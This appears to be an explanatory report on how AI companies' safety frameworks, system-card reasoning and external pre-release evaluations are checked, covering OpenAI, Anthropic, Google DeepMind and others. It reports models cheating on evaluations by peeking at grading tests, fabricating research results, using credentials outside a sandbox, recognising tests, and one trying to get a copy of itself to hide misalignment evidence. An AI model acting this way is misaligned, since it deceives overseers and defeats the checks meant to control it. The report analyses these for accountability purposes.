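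xAI's better showing than OpenAI on this evidence is probably misleading. SaferAI had scored xAI's framework far below OpenAI's for risk treatment, so xAI probably had less to implement. A company that describes its unfinished work honestly will also look worse than one that overstates its progress. Comparing the two companies requires checking how much each promised as well as how much of that it has implemented.

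### OpenAI and Senate Bill 53

Since January 2026, a large developer can violate California's Senate Bill 53 by breaking its own framework or by making misleading statements about its compliance. Within weeks, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law.

On 5 February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that OpenAI treated as "High" risk for cyberattacks. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for such models to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that The Midas Project saw no sign of these safeguards at the model's release.

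OpenAI replied that it hadn't needed them. It interpreted the requirement as applying only if a model combines high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI called the wording of its framework ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the new model's system card. It had concluded that the model lacked this autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its safety advisory group. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

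OpenAI's reading makes some sense, because safeguards against a model that pursues its own ends matter less if the model can't do much without supervision. But OpenAI's evidence is weaker than its reasoning. Its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), a summary of the safety report, advertises the model's ability to "take on long-running tasks" involving research and the use of tools. It also says that users can steer the model as it works, so the two claims don't strictly contradict each other, but an outsider can't tell from them where long-running tasks end and long-range autonomy begins.

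The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. This is a demanding standard, because no test can prove that an ability is absent. The group's other argument, that OpenAI could have clarified the rule before the release if it was unclear, is harder to answer. Instead, the public learned OpenAI's interpretation from the report that came with the model.

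Nathan Calvin read the documents and thought the original rule was clear. He is the general counsel of Encode, the advocacy group led by Index reviewer Sneha Revanur. Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, told Nolan that the law requires very little of companies. They can choose their own safety plan and change it when they need to, he said, as long as they don't violate it or lie about it.

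California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and his office does not appear to have announced a finding on the allegation since. He sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. The first page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and does not mention Senate Bill 53.

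California's lawsuit against OpenAI is partly about broken promises. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, but failed to follow its own internal policies. No court has ruled on these claims yet. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the state was singling out OpenAI for a problem every major AI company had identified. He added that OpenAI had published detailed reports on the Hugging Face break-in and strengthened its safeguards.

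A state attorney general can issue subpoenas, a power that watchdogs lack. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. But the office accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages, and of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If an attorney general struggles to find out whether a company kept its word, a nonprofit reading system cards will miss a great deal.

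### Promises that companies withdraw

Companies can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped this pledge when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. The Index reviewers saw a similar retreat at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Axios reported that they called it "moving the goalposts".

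In February 2025, Google had already made its promises depend on its competitors. It warned in its framework that adopting the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Google reasoned that some safeguards do much less good if only one company uses them.

This argument is reasonable for some dangers. If a competitor sells a model that can help someone build a biological weapon, Google does little to protect the public by withholding an equally capable one. The argument is much weaker when a company's own model causes the damage. If OpenAI had paused the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, it would have prevented that attack whatever its competitors were doing.

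A condition about competitors also makes a promise harder to check. To tell whether Anthropic had a significant lead, outsiders would have to know how capable each company's unreleased models were, and Anthropic can't see its competitors' unreleased models either. Anthropic would probably judge for itself whether its promise applied.

Suppose a company made ten promises, kept eight, broke one and openly withdrew one. A grader who counts the withdrawal as a broken promise would give it 80%. A grader who ignores withdrawn promises would give it 89%, or eight out of nine. Under the second rule, a company can improve its score by withdrawing any promise it is about to break.

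It would be unfair to count every withdrawal as a broken promise. Companies wrote their first frameworks when they knew much less about the risks, and some early promises were probably mistakes. A company that expects punishment for any change will also promise less, and announcing a change is more honest than quietly ignoring a promise. Senate Bill 53, as Johnston describes it, accounts for this by letting companies revise their plans.

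Graders should probably record withdrawn promises separately, with the old wording, the new wording, the date and the company's reason. They should also ask how close the company was to having to act on the promise. A company that drops a pause pledge years before its models become dangerous may have found a better plan. If it drops the pledge just as its tests can no longer rule out the danger, it has withdrawn the promise just when it was meant to apply, and a grader who cares about reliability should treat that almost as harshly as a broken promise.

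According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Those bans took effect immediately, so the companies may have turned down some work while they lasted. A pledge to pause development, by contrast, requires nothing of a company until a model becomes too dangerous to continue, so a company that withdraws the pledge before then gets credit for a promise it never had to keep.

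## Checking the reasoning in companies' safety reports

A company can keep its promise to test a model and still draw the wrong conclusion from the results. Some outsiders therefore check the reasoning in system cards. They take a claim, such as that a model can't meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, find the test results the company cites for it, and ask whether those results imply it. The documents are public, but reviewers need to know the tests well enough to notice when a company treats a worrying score as reassuring.

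### What a sound argument needs

Until mid-2025, most of these claims were about what a model couldn't do. A sound argument for a claim of this kind has six steps:

1. The company describes the threat: who might do harm with the model's help, and which skill they currently lack.
2. It picks a test that any model with that skill would pass.
3. It makes a serious effort at elicitation.
4. Before seeing the results, it sets a threshold, the score that would count as dangerous.
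5. It reports the result with enough context to interpret it, such as how well human experts do on the same questions.
6. It explains why that result supports its conclusion.

The reasoning is that a dangerous model would pass the test, so a model that fails isn't dangerous. This works only if a dangerous model really would pass, which depends on the choice of test and on how well the testers draw out the model's abilities. A pass doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, since a model might answer textbook questions well and still be useless to someone in a laboratory. But once a model passes, the company can't cite that test as evidence of safety and needs a different one.

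The threshold has to come before the result because a company with a finished product has a strong incentive to find any score acceptable.

### The June 2025 analysis

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) checked the reasoning in recent reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He was still running AI Lab Watch at the time, and put further details on a second website, AI Safety Claims Analysis. He wrote under the post that he was building the second site because the companies ran and interpreted their evals badly, and though some experts knew this, nobody had written it up.

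The most striking gap was in OpenAI's report on its o3 model. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of the High level for biology and gave results from four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI said the test was approaching saturation, the point at which it can no longer distinguish between strong models. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI didn't explain why o3 still fell short of High, or what score would have led it to rate the model High.

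OpenAI could have argued that answering questions about a laboratory procedure is much easier than guiding a novice through it. That may well be true, but then the four tests couldn't settle the matter, and OpenAI must have relied on some other evidence or judgment.

Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't "consistently or completely" enable progress through the key bottleneck stages. The company mentioned open-ended red teaming, but the only results it published came from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Readers couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind thought the model was weaker than an expert or thought it would be safe even if it were stronger.

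When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 together in May 2025, it said that Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities but that Sonnet 4 was below the thresholds of concern. Anthropic published thresholds for many of its tests, but it mostly didn't explain what they meant or which tests had determined its conclusions. Stein-Perlman called two of the thresholds "absurd". Anthropic also repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but this is weak evidence that Sonnet 4 was below the thresholds, because a model can be less capable than a dangerous one and still be dangerous.

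Anthropic had also changed how it used one of these tests without saying so. In its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it said it no longer thought LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, could rule out danger, because the models did too well on it. In the Claude 4 report, it said only that the new models were below the LAB-Bench threshold.

The arguments about hacking had similar gaps. OpenAI said that its models didn't do well enough on professional-level "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. But its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI didn't say what score would have been too high. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4 had generally done better than Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks, but gave no scores. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of the three. Google DeepMind's claim was the most convincing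 because its scores were fairly low, but the company didn't state a threshold either.

### How elicitation changes a score

Companies disclose so little about elicitation that Stein-Perlman thought a systematic analysis was impossible, and he admitted cherry-picking his examples. Two of them are still worth examining.

RE-Bench is a set of AI research tasks from METR, on which a human expert scores very roughly 1. On a subset of these tasks, Anthropic got 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 from the previous version, informally known as Sonnet 3.6. METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same subset. The gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was 0.30, ten times the 0.03 that Anthropic gained by moving to the newer model. If METR's advantage had carried over to Sonnet 3.7, that model would have scored between 0.54 and 0.58, more than twice what Anthropic reported.

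Anthropic said that its scores were "not directly comparable" with METR's because of differences in infrastructure. Stein-Perlman assumed that Anthropic's elicitation was worse. He allowed that there might be a good reason for this, but thought Anthropic should explain it. Anthropic's caution about comparing the scores is reasonable, because testers can differ in how much time they allow or whether they count the best of several runs. But if an unexplained difference in method can more than double a score, readers have little reason to treat the lower figure as the limit of the model's ability.

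The other example is Google DeepMind's only test of AI research skills. The company originally gave the model one attempt at each task and reported a score of about 0.15. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, it got about 0.72.

Eight independent attempts with a 15% chance each would produce at least one success about 73% of the time (1 − 0.85^8). If the model always succeeded at the same 15% of tasks and always failed the rest, extra attempts would make no difference. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so neither case is exactly right, but the large jump suggests that the model could do most of the tasks, but unreliably.

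A score that counts several attempts is more useful than a single-attempt score when the user can recognise a good answer. An AI researcher can often run ten versions of a program and keep the fastest, but a novice with ten sets of laboratory instructions may not know which is correct. The case for counting several attempts is therefore strongest for AI research, but OpenAI and Anthropic allowed only one attempt on AI research tasks. Anthropic had previously planned to allow ten, reasoning that if a model succeeds 10% of the time, someone can probably improve it to succeed much more often.

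Stein-Perlman's third example, from Meta, shows that an argument can be bad even if its conclusion is true. Meta had taken low scores on some hacking tests as evidence that its model wasn't dangerous. Other researchers redid the tests with better elicitation, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman agreed that the model wasn't a dangerous hacker, but Meta's tests hadn't shown this, since a dangerous model might have scored just as low on them.

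### What commenters objected to

One commenter under the post defended the companies' very high thresholds. Tests at the time didn't require a model to keep track of a large project or to learn as it worked, so a model could beat experts on them and still be much less useful in practice. This is probably the best defence of OpenAI's conclusion about o3. But it assumed that the tests were "basically worthless as capability markers", and a company that believes this can't also cite them as evidence of safety. The commenter also couldn't see why, on this view, Anthropic would consider one of its two models dangerous and not the other.

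Another commenter asked who decides what counts as a good test. Nobody has that authority, but Stein-Perlman's main complaint doesn't depend on anyone having it. A company could choose its own tests and thresholds and still explain how the scores led to its conclusion. He thought explaining this should be easy, whereas better elicitation and real accountability would take more work.

A third commenter thought the companies' hacking tests clearly understated what the models could do. They claimed that Sonnet 4 could find previously unknown software flaws, and that a tester who couldn't get it to do so had a "skill issue".

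Stein-Perlman wasn't sure how much all this mattered. He wrote that good tests were better than nothing, but he didn't expect the results to much affect companies' safeguards or their decisions about training and release.

### Comparing the reports with a checklist

Four months later, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked the companies' reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a checklist the three researchers had helped write. It sets out what a company should report about its chemical and biological benchmarks.

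STREAM's 28 criteria cover a test's relevance to a threat, its construction and scoring, elicitation, the model's performance, comparison with people or another baseline, and interpretation of the results. Some are alternatives that depend, for example, on whether people or a model graded the answers, so no test has to meet all 28.

For most tests, two researchers independently judged whether the report satisfied each criterion fully, partly or not at all. Only one researcher made the initial assessment of the Gemini report. All three researchers then met to settle disagreements, by vote if necessary, and sent their findings to the companies' safety teams for comment.

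OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one of its tests, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's at most 5 of 19. A report combining the best practices of all three would have at least partly met 16 of 23, so each company could have improved a lot by adopting the others' practices.

The researchers also added the human scores missing from the Gemini report. Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison on one virology test favors the model, because the experts took a harder version that required them to pick every correct answer. Even so, the human scores make Google DeepMind's conclusion much harder to accept without further explanation.

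The format of the same virology test can hide progress. OpenAI used an easier version with one correct answer per question, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. When the test's developer, SecureBio, ran the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have thought that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

None of the three reports met the remaining seven criteria. For example, none included a sample question, full details of the elicitation or a concrete description of the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. Stein-Perlman had also complained that these thresholds were missing. Reed and colleagues note that OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" internally, so its problem may be what it publishes rather than how it decides.

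STREAM measures how well a company reports its benchmarks, so a company could meet every criterion and still draw a bad conclusion. The comparison also excluded uplift trials and red teaming, which the companies may have relied on more heavily. Reed and colleagues suggest that when details are too sensitive to publish, companies show them to an independent third party, who could then publicly confirm that the testing followed good practice.

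In November 2026, Free Systems' *Model Cards* brought these comparisons to a less specialised audience. It turned system cards into trading cards that let readers compare models and look for gaps in the safety evidence.

### From weak models to strong safeguards

By the time of the STREAM comparison, the companies had begun to argue that safeguards made their models safe. Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (2025) explained that the company released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would meaningfully help someone acquire biological weapons. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI expected its coming models to reach its high-risk class for biology. By the end of August, Google DeepMind and xAI were also saying that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. These companies could no longer argue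 that such models were too weak to be dangerous, so they had to argue that filters would block dangerous answers and that good security would prevent anyone from stealing the weights.

An argument about safeguards needs the same six steps, but the test is an attack on the safeguards, and elicitation corresponds to how skilled and persistent the attackers are. The threshold is the number of successful attacks the company will tolerate.

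Outsiders can see less of this evidence. Reed and colleagues could look up human scores for Gemini's tests because the benchmarks' developers had published them. Nobody publishes an equivalent for a company's filters, and a company has good reasons not to reveal which attacks nearly worked. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI described their filters and gave some evidence that they were robust. Google DeepMind disclosed almost nothing about its safeguards, and xAI said it had filters but didn't explain how they worked.

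OpenAI's hacking safeguards are a more recent example. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level. By September, it was sure that Astra had. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The case for releasing it therefore depends on the model's safeguards and behaviour.

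The card reports some demanding tests. In one set of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals), half came from an attacker model that OpenAI hadn't used to train Astra. This helps show whether Astra had learned to resist jailbreaks in general or only familiar ones. In longer conversations, the attackers could adapt to Astra's answers, and Astra passed only if it resisted all of a given number of attempts. Stein-Perlman had wanted companies to count several attempts when measuring dangerous skills, and this test applies the same idea to safeguards. The tests left out the filters that OpenAI uses in its products, so real attackers should have a harder time.

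Robustness rose from 96.23% to 99.79% on OpenAI's tests of malicious instructions hidden in material such as web pages. But if each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would still have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 330 attempts.

OpenAI's handling of Astra is also evidence against Stein-Perlman's expectation that test results wouldn't affect companies' decisions much. OpenAI paused the internal Astra work that didn't yet have the safeguards its framework required.

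### Claims about how a model behaves

Companies now also rely on alignment assessments, which test whether a model tends to deceive people, exceed its instructions or otherwise act against its developer's intentions. These assessments mattered much less in June 2025. When a commenter asked why Anthropic had said so little about Claude blackmailing people in a test scenario, Stein-Perlman answered that he had written about capabilities because the companies' safety case depended on them. Anthropic said that its safety case didn't depend on its alignment tests.

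Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes an explicit argument about alignment in eight numbered claims, including that Anthropic's models probably lack strong covert capabilities and that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely. The numbering lets a critic attack one claim and then see which conclusions depend on it.

The hardest part of such an argument is inferring a model's behaviour in real use from its behaviour in tests. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep it away from other systems. It used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude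 models to express suspicion that it was in a test. The lower rate could reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests or both.

Anthropic acknowledges that this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict, and says it also uses other evidence, such as monitoring during training and reviews of internal transcripts. OpenAI added a similar warning to the Astra card six days after publishing it, writing that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". That caveat applies to every alignment assessment, including those with excellent scores.

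Frequent releases create another problem. In the Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic explains what has changed since earlier assessments instead of making the full case for the model's alignment again. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of the card, reports that Anthropic considered five of the eight claims unchanged. It found weaker support for two others, but said they had previously had more than they needed. Mowshowitz liked the format and mostly accepted the conclusion, but he worried that Anthropic could dismiss small changes one by one until the original argument no longer held.

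### The Mythos 5.2 card, step by step

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and judged that the model was below the company's CB-2 threshold, which concerns help with creating novel chemical or biological weapons. The table applies the six steps to the evidence that Mowshowitz quotes from the card.

| Step | Evidence for the claim | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Help with creating novel weapons, as opposed to known ones | Yes |
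| Test | Teams, including experts, work on research problems with the model; graders score their reports | Mostly |
| Elicitation | People use the model for hours with tools, but report "significant operational issues" | Partly |
| Threshold | Mowshowitz couldn't tell what score would have triggered CB-2 | Not clearly |
| Result | Scores, estimates of time saved, a comparison with an earlier model | Yes |
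| Conclusion | Specific weaknesses that would hold back a weapons developer | Mostly |

This is much better than six multiple-choice tests. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without the model, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it. Sixteen hours is two working days, so by the graders' estimate the model made the teams seven or eight times faster. But it didn't make their plans good, since no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

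To support its conclusion, Anthropic also reported that the model overestimated how novel minor variations were and misjudged which technical details mattered. These teams included experts who might have corrected such mistakes, but their plans were still not very feasible. The evidence on elicitation is weaker, because some of the operational problems came from the product and its tools, and a determined group might fix those.

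Mowshowitz agreed that the model was probably below CB-2, but he wanted to know what higher number would have put it above. He doubted that the method would catch a sudden improvement in advance. In June 2026, Anthropic called its decision that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models.

The missing threshold is partly deliberate. According to *Section 2*, an outside digest of an earlier Anthropic card, the company's 2026 policy puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk. An overall assessment can use more of the evidence, but the company can also more easily skew it towards the answer it wants. Reed and colleagues had proposed a sensible compromise, in which the company would publish in advance a set of results that would indicate a substantially higher risk, but could still revise its interpretation.

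For AI research, Anthropic set a numerical threshold, a doubling of the pace of its AI research and development. The card says Anthropic believes that internal use of Mythos 5.2 doesn't double that pace. Mowshowitz cites an estimate of 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. In 100 repeats of the calculation, 32 results were 2 or higher.

Whether Anthropic's conclusion follows depends on the standard of proof. The estimate supports the claim that the speed-up is probably below 2, but Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had to rule out a speed-up above 2, and the estimate can't do that. The dispute became less important the day after the release, when Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. The threshold applies when Anthropic either observes or expects such an acceleration.

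## Testing models before release

An external evaluator can check a company's scores by running its own tests on the model. If the company did little to elicit the model's full capabilities, the evaluator may get a much higher score, as METR did on RE-Bench. If the two scores agree, the company's figure becomes more credible.

Outside experts can run new tests on a model without checking the company's own. The Future of Life Institute looked for independent experts who had verified the accuracy of a company's dangerous capability evaluations, and found no mention of any for the nine flagship models in its July 2026 Index. At best, readers get a few outside measurements alongside many unchecked ones from the company.

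### Little access in 2024

In May 2024, Stein-Perlman wrote on AI Lab Watch that METR did not regularly test the leading companies' models before release, though many people in AI safety assumed it did. METR had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 in the first half of 2023, but seemed to have had no special access since. He knew of only one recent case of a company giving an evaluator early access. Google DeepMind had apparently shared two Gemini models with the UK's AI Security Institute, but with their safety training still in place, and it hadn't let the testers fine-tune the models (train them further).

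Stein-Perlman argued that evaluators need deeper access than users will get. If a few testers spend two weeks trying and failing to get dangerous help from a finished product, one of its millions of users may still succeed. If the testers also fail with a version that has no filters and no training to refuse, the public is much less likely to succeed with the finished product. Deeper access matters even more for judging the danger of stolen weights.

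He also distinguished this work from the external red teaming that companies had promised the White House. A red-teaming exercise typically gave several specialists, such as biologists, about ten hours each to look for dangerous behaviour. An external evaluator brings expertise in elicitation and standardised tests that may have taken 10,000 hours to develop. Most leading companies said they had done external red teaming, but this did not replace the more systematic tests.

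### From contract to publication

An engagement usually has six steps, and each can limit what the public learns:

1. The company and the evaluator agree on a contract, which covers the subject of the tests, any payment and confidentiality. The company chooses the evaluator, so it can avoid one it expects to be difficult.
2. The company gives the evaluator access to one or more versions of the model. If safeguards remain in place, a failure to find danger is weaker evidence.
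3. The company sets the dates and usually caps the number of queries. A short deadline or a low cap means fewer attempts at each task.
4. The evaluator runs its tests. The company may still be changing the model, so the results may not apply exactly to the released version.
5. The company reviews the draft for confidential information. Depending on the contract, it may also be able to remove conclusions.
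6. The evaluator publishes a report, the company publishes a summary, or the findings stay private.

The fourth problem can also affect a company's own tests. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final safety evaluations, and that the model card summary didn't mention them.

### Who tested which models in 2026

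By 2026, outside testing had become much more common. The table combines the companies' answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey with information from their system cards.

| | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Meta, Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | UK and US government institutes, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and others | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis and possibly others | UK AI Security Institute | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and five others |
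| Deepest access reported | No safety training or filters | No filters | Unreleased version, with its chain of thought | No safety training or filters |
| Longest continuous access | 2 to 3 weeks | 2 to 3 weeks | Not stated | Not stated |
| Payment | Offered to all; some decline | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Publication | Evaluator after company review, or OpenAI | Google DeepMind's own summary | Evaluator after company review, or Anthropic's summary | Not stated |

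OpenAI and Meta now offer evaluators the kind of model Stein-Perlman had wanted them to have. None of the companies reported going further by letting outsiders fine-tune a model without restrictions or work directly with its weights. OpenAI did show the UK institute prototypes of its safeguards and the reasoning of the models that monitor users, which made weaknesses easier to find. Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside tests, and the institute found no public record of any for the latest models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral.

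Two or three weeks is probably enough to run a prepared set of tests, but not to design new ones for an unexpected ability. Evaluators are also short of staff. METR didn't test GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked capacity and partly because it was already working on a longer assessment of OpenAI.

The same few organisations do much of this testing. Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for scheming, tested models for three of the four companies. It found no evidence that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophe through scheming than the earlier models used for comparison. This finding does not establish how dangerous those earlier models were.

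### Who pays, and who can publish

The survey asked whether companies had commissioned "independent" testers, which it defined as those with no financial or governance ties to the company. OpenAI answered yes, but its list of testers with no financial ties included only METR and the two government institutes, not Apollo Research, SecureBio or Irregular. Google DeepMind also pays its evaluators for their time. Both companies say payment never depends on the findings.

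This rules out the crudest bias. But an evaluator that gets its income from a handful of AI companies still has a reason not to upset them, and a company doesn't have to explain why it hired a different evaluator for its next model. METR avoids this problem because it is funded by donations and accepts no pay for its work. Even so, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, companies give it access and tokens (credits for using their models), which it also uses for its own research and engineering. If a company stopped working with METR, METR would lose the access and tokens that company provides.

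Evaluators with financial ties can still publish unwelcome results. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that OpenAI's model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. The best models on the same test refused over 90% of the high-risk prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) calls the launch's safeguards "our most robust yet". Both statements could be true, since OpenAI was comparing the safeguards with its own earlier ones, but a reader of the system card's opening would probably have expected a better score. In its report, SecureBio also thanks OpenAI for the opportunity and looks forward to more work with AI companies, which is unsurprising because it needs them to invite it back.

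The rules on publication matter at least as much as the money. None of the companies that answered this question had promised in advance to publish an evaluator's full report. Google DeepMind publishes only its own summary and has the final say over the wording. OpenAI lets evaluators publish freely about their tests of the released model, but they need its approval to publish results from before the release. Evaluators can't avoid this restriction by repeating every test later, because the public version has safeguards that the earlier one lacked. Anthropic has a similar rule for the lowest of its three tiers of evaluators, which includes SecureBio, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

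### When staff get the model first

The survey also asked whether companies had finished external tests before or after "broad internal deployment", meaning that many teams within the company could use the model for normal work. OpenAI answered "after" and did not choose the option for companies that had finished their external tests for scheming and cyberattack skills first. Another company answered "before", so testing first is evidently possible.

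OpenAI's outside evaluators may have started earlier, and the company's answer doesn't show how long its staff used the model before the evaluators finished. During that time, staff were using a model that nobody outside the company had finished assessing. If the model had tried to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company, it could have done so before outsiders had judged whether it was safe to release.

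OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that internal use becomes a concern once a model is highly skilled at hacking, because such a model could plausibly succeed at sabotage if it were also inclined to try and able to work alone for long periods. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.5, the model it was describing, High for cyber risk, so the concern applied to it at least in part. OpenAI said it monitors its internal coding agents and is speeding up work on other safeguards. The monitoring may well catch a misbehaving agent, but OpenAI runs it itself. The Index recommends that OpenAI evaluate these risks before broad internal use, which seems right.

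### METR and GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given METR the final model, a version without guardrails, and access to the model's full chain of thought. METR tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) defines this as the time people would need for tasks that the AI has a 50% chance of completing.

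The model cheated too often for METR to get a reliable answer. In one software task, it hid code in an early submission to reveal the tests that METR would use to grade it. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimate depended on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
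|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research and was below the Critical level for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. Because its own measurement had failed, METR based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which it got from OpenAI.

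OpenAI went further in its system card, claiming that the model was also below High, the level beneath Critical. METR's conclusion is consistent with this but doesn't confirm it. METR and OpenAI agree more clearly about the model's behaviour. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users had asked for more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. It also acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in the system card, according to R&D World.

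METR found this openness somewhat reassuring, reasoning that if OpenAI could detect cheating and was willing to share it, the company would probably also detect something worse. METR would be more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to hide it. In one of the incidents OpenAI shared, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. As with Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2, a clean result would show little. METR thought that distinguishing real improvement from better concealment would require deep access to a company's internal systems, which ordinary testing before release doesn't provide.

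METR also disclosed that, under its contract, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR understood informally that the teams would check only for confidential information, and said it hadn't changed its conclusions or tone because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

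### The UK institute and Claude Mythos Preview

Government institutes can build up a longer record for comparison. The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out that the UK's AI Security Institute had early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and has run the same tests of hacking skill since 2023. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives results for two types of test.

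Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The other type of test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit on computing power, so the institute expected it to do better with more.

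The simulated network had no defenders, and the model wasn't penalised for actions that would normally trigger an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks once it had access to them, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against strong defences. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported that the model can't reliably attack hardened networks, but the institute hadn't tested that.

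According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Anthropic said that the model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser, and had written programs to exploit them without human guidance. The British tests make this more believable by showing that the model can take over a simulated network, but they don't verify how many flaws it found.

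*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The increase could be luck, because a model with a true success rate of 45% would succeed three times or fewer in about 27% of sets of ten attempts, and six times or more in about 26%. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. This is better evidence of improvement. Anyone relying on the April results would have underestimated the May version.

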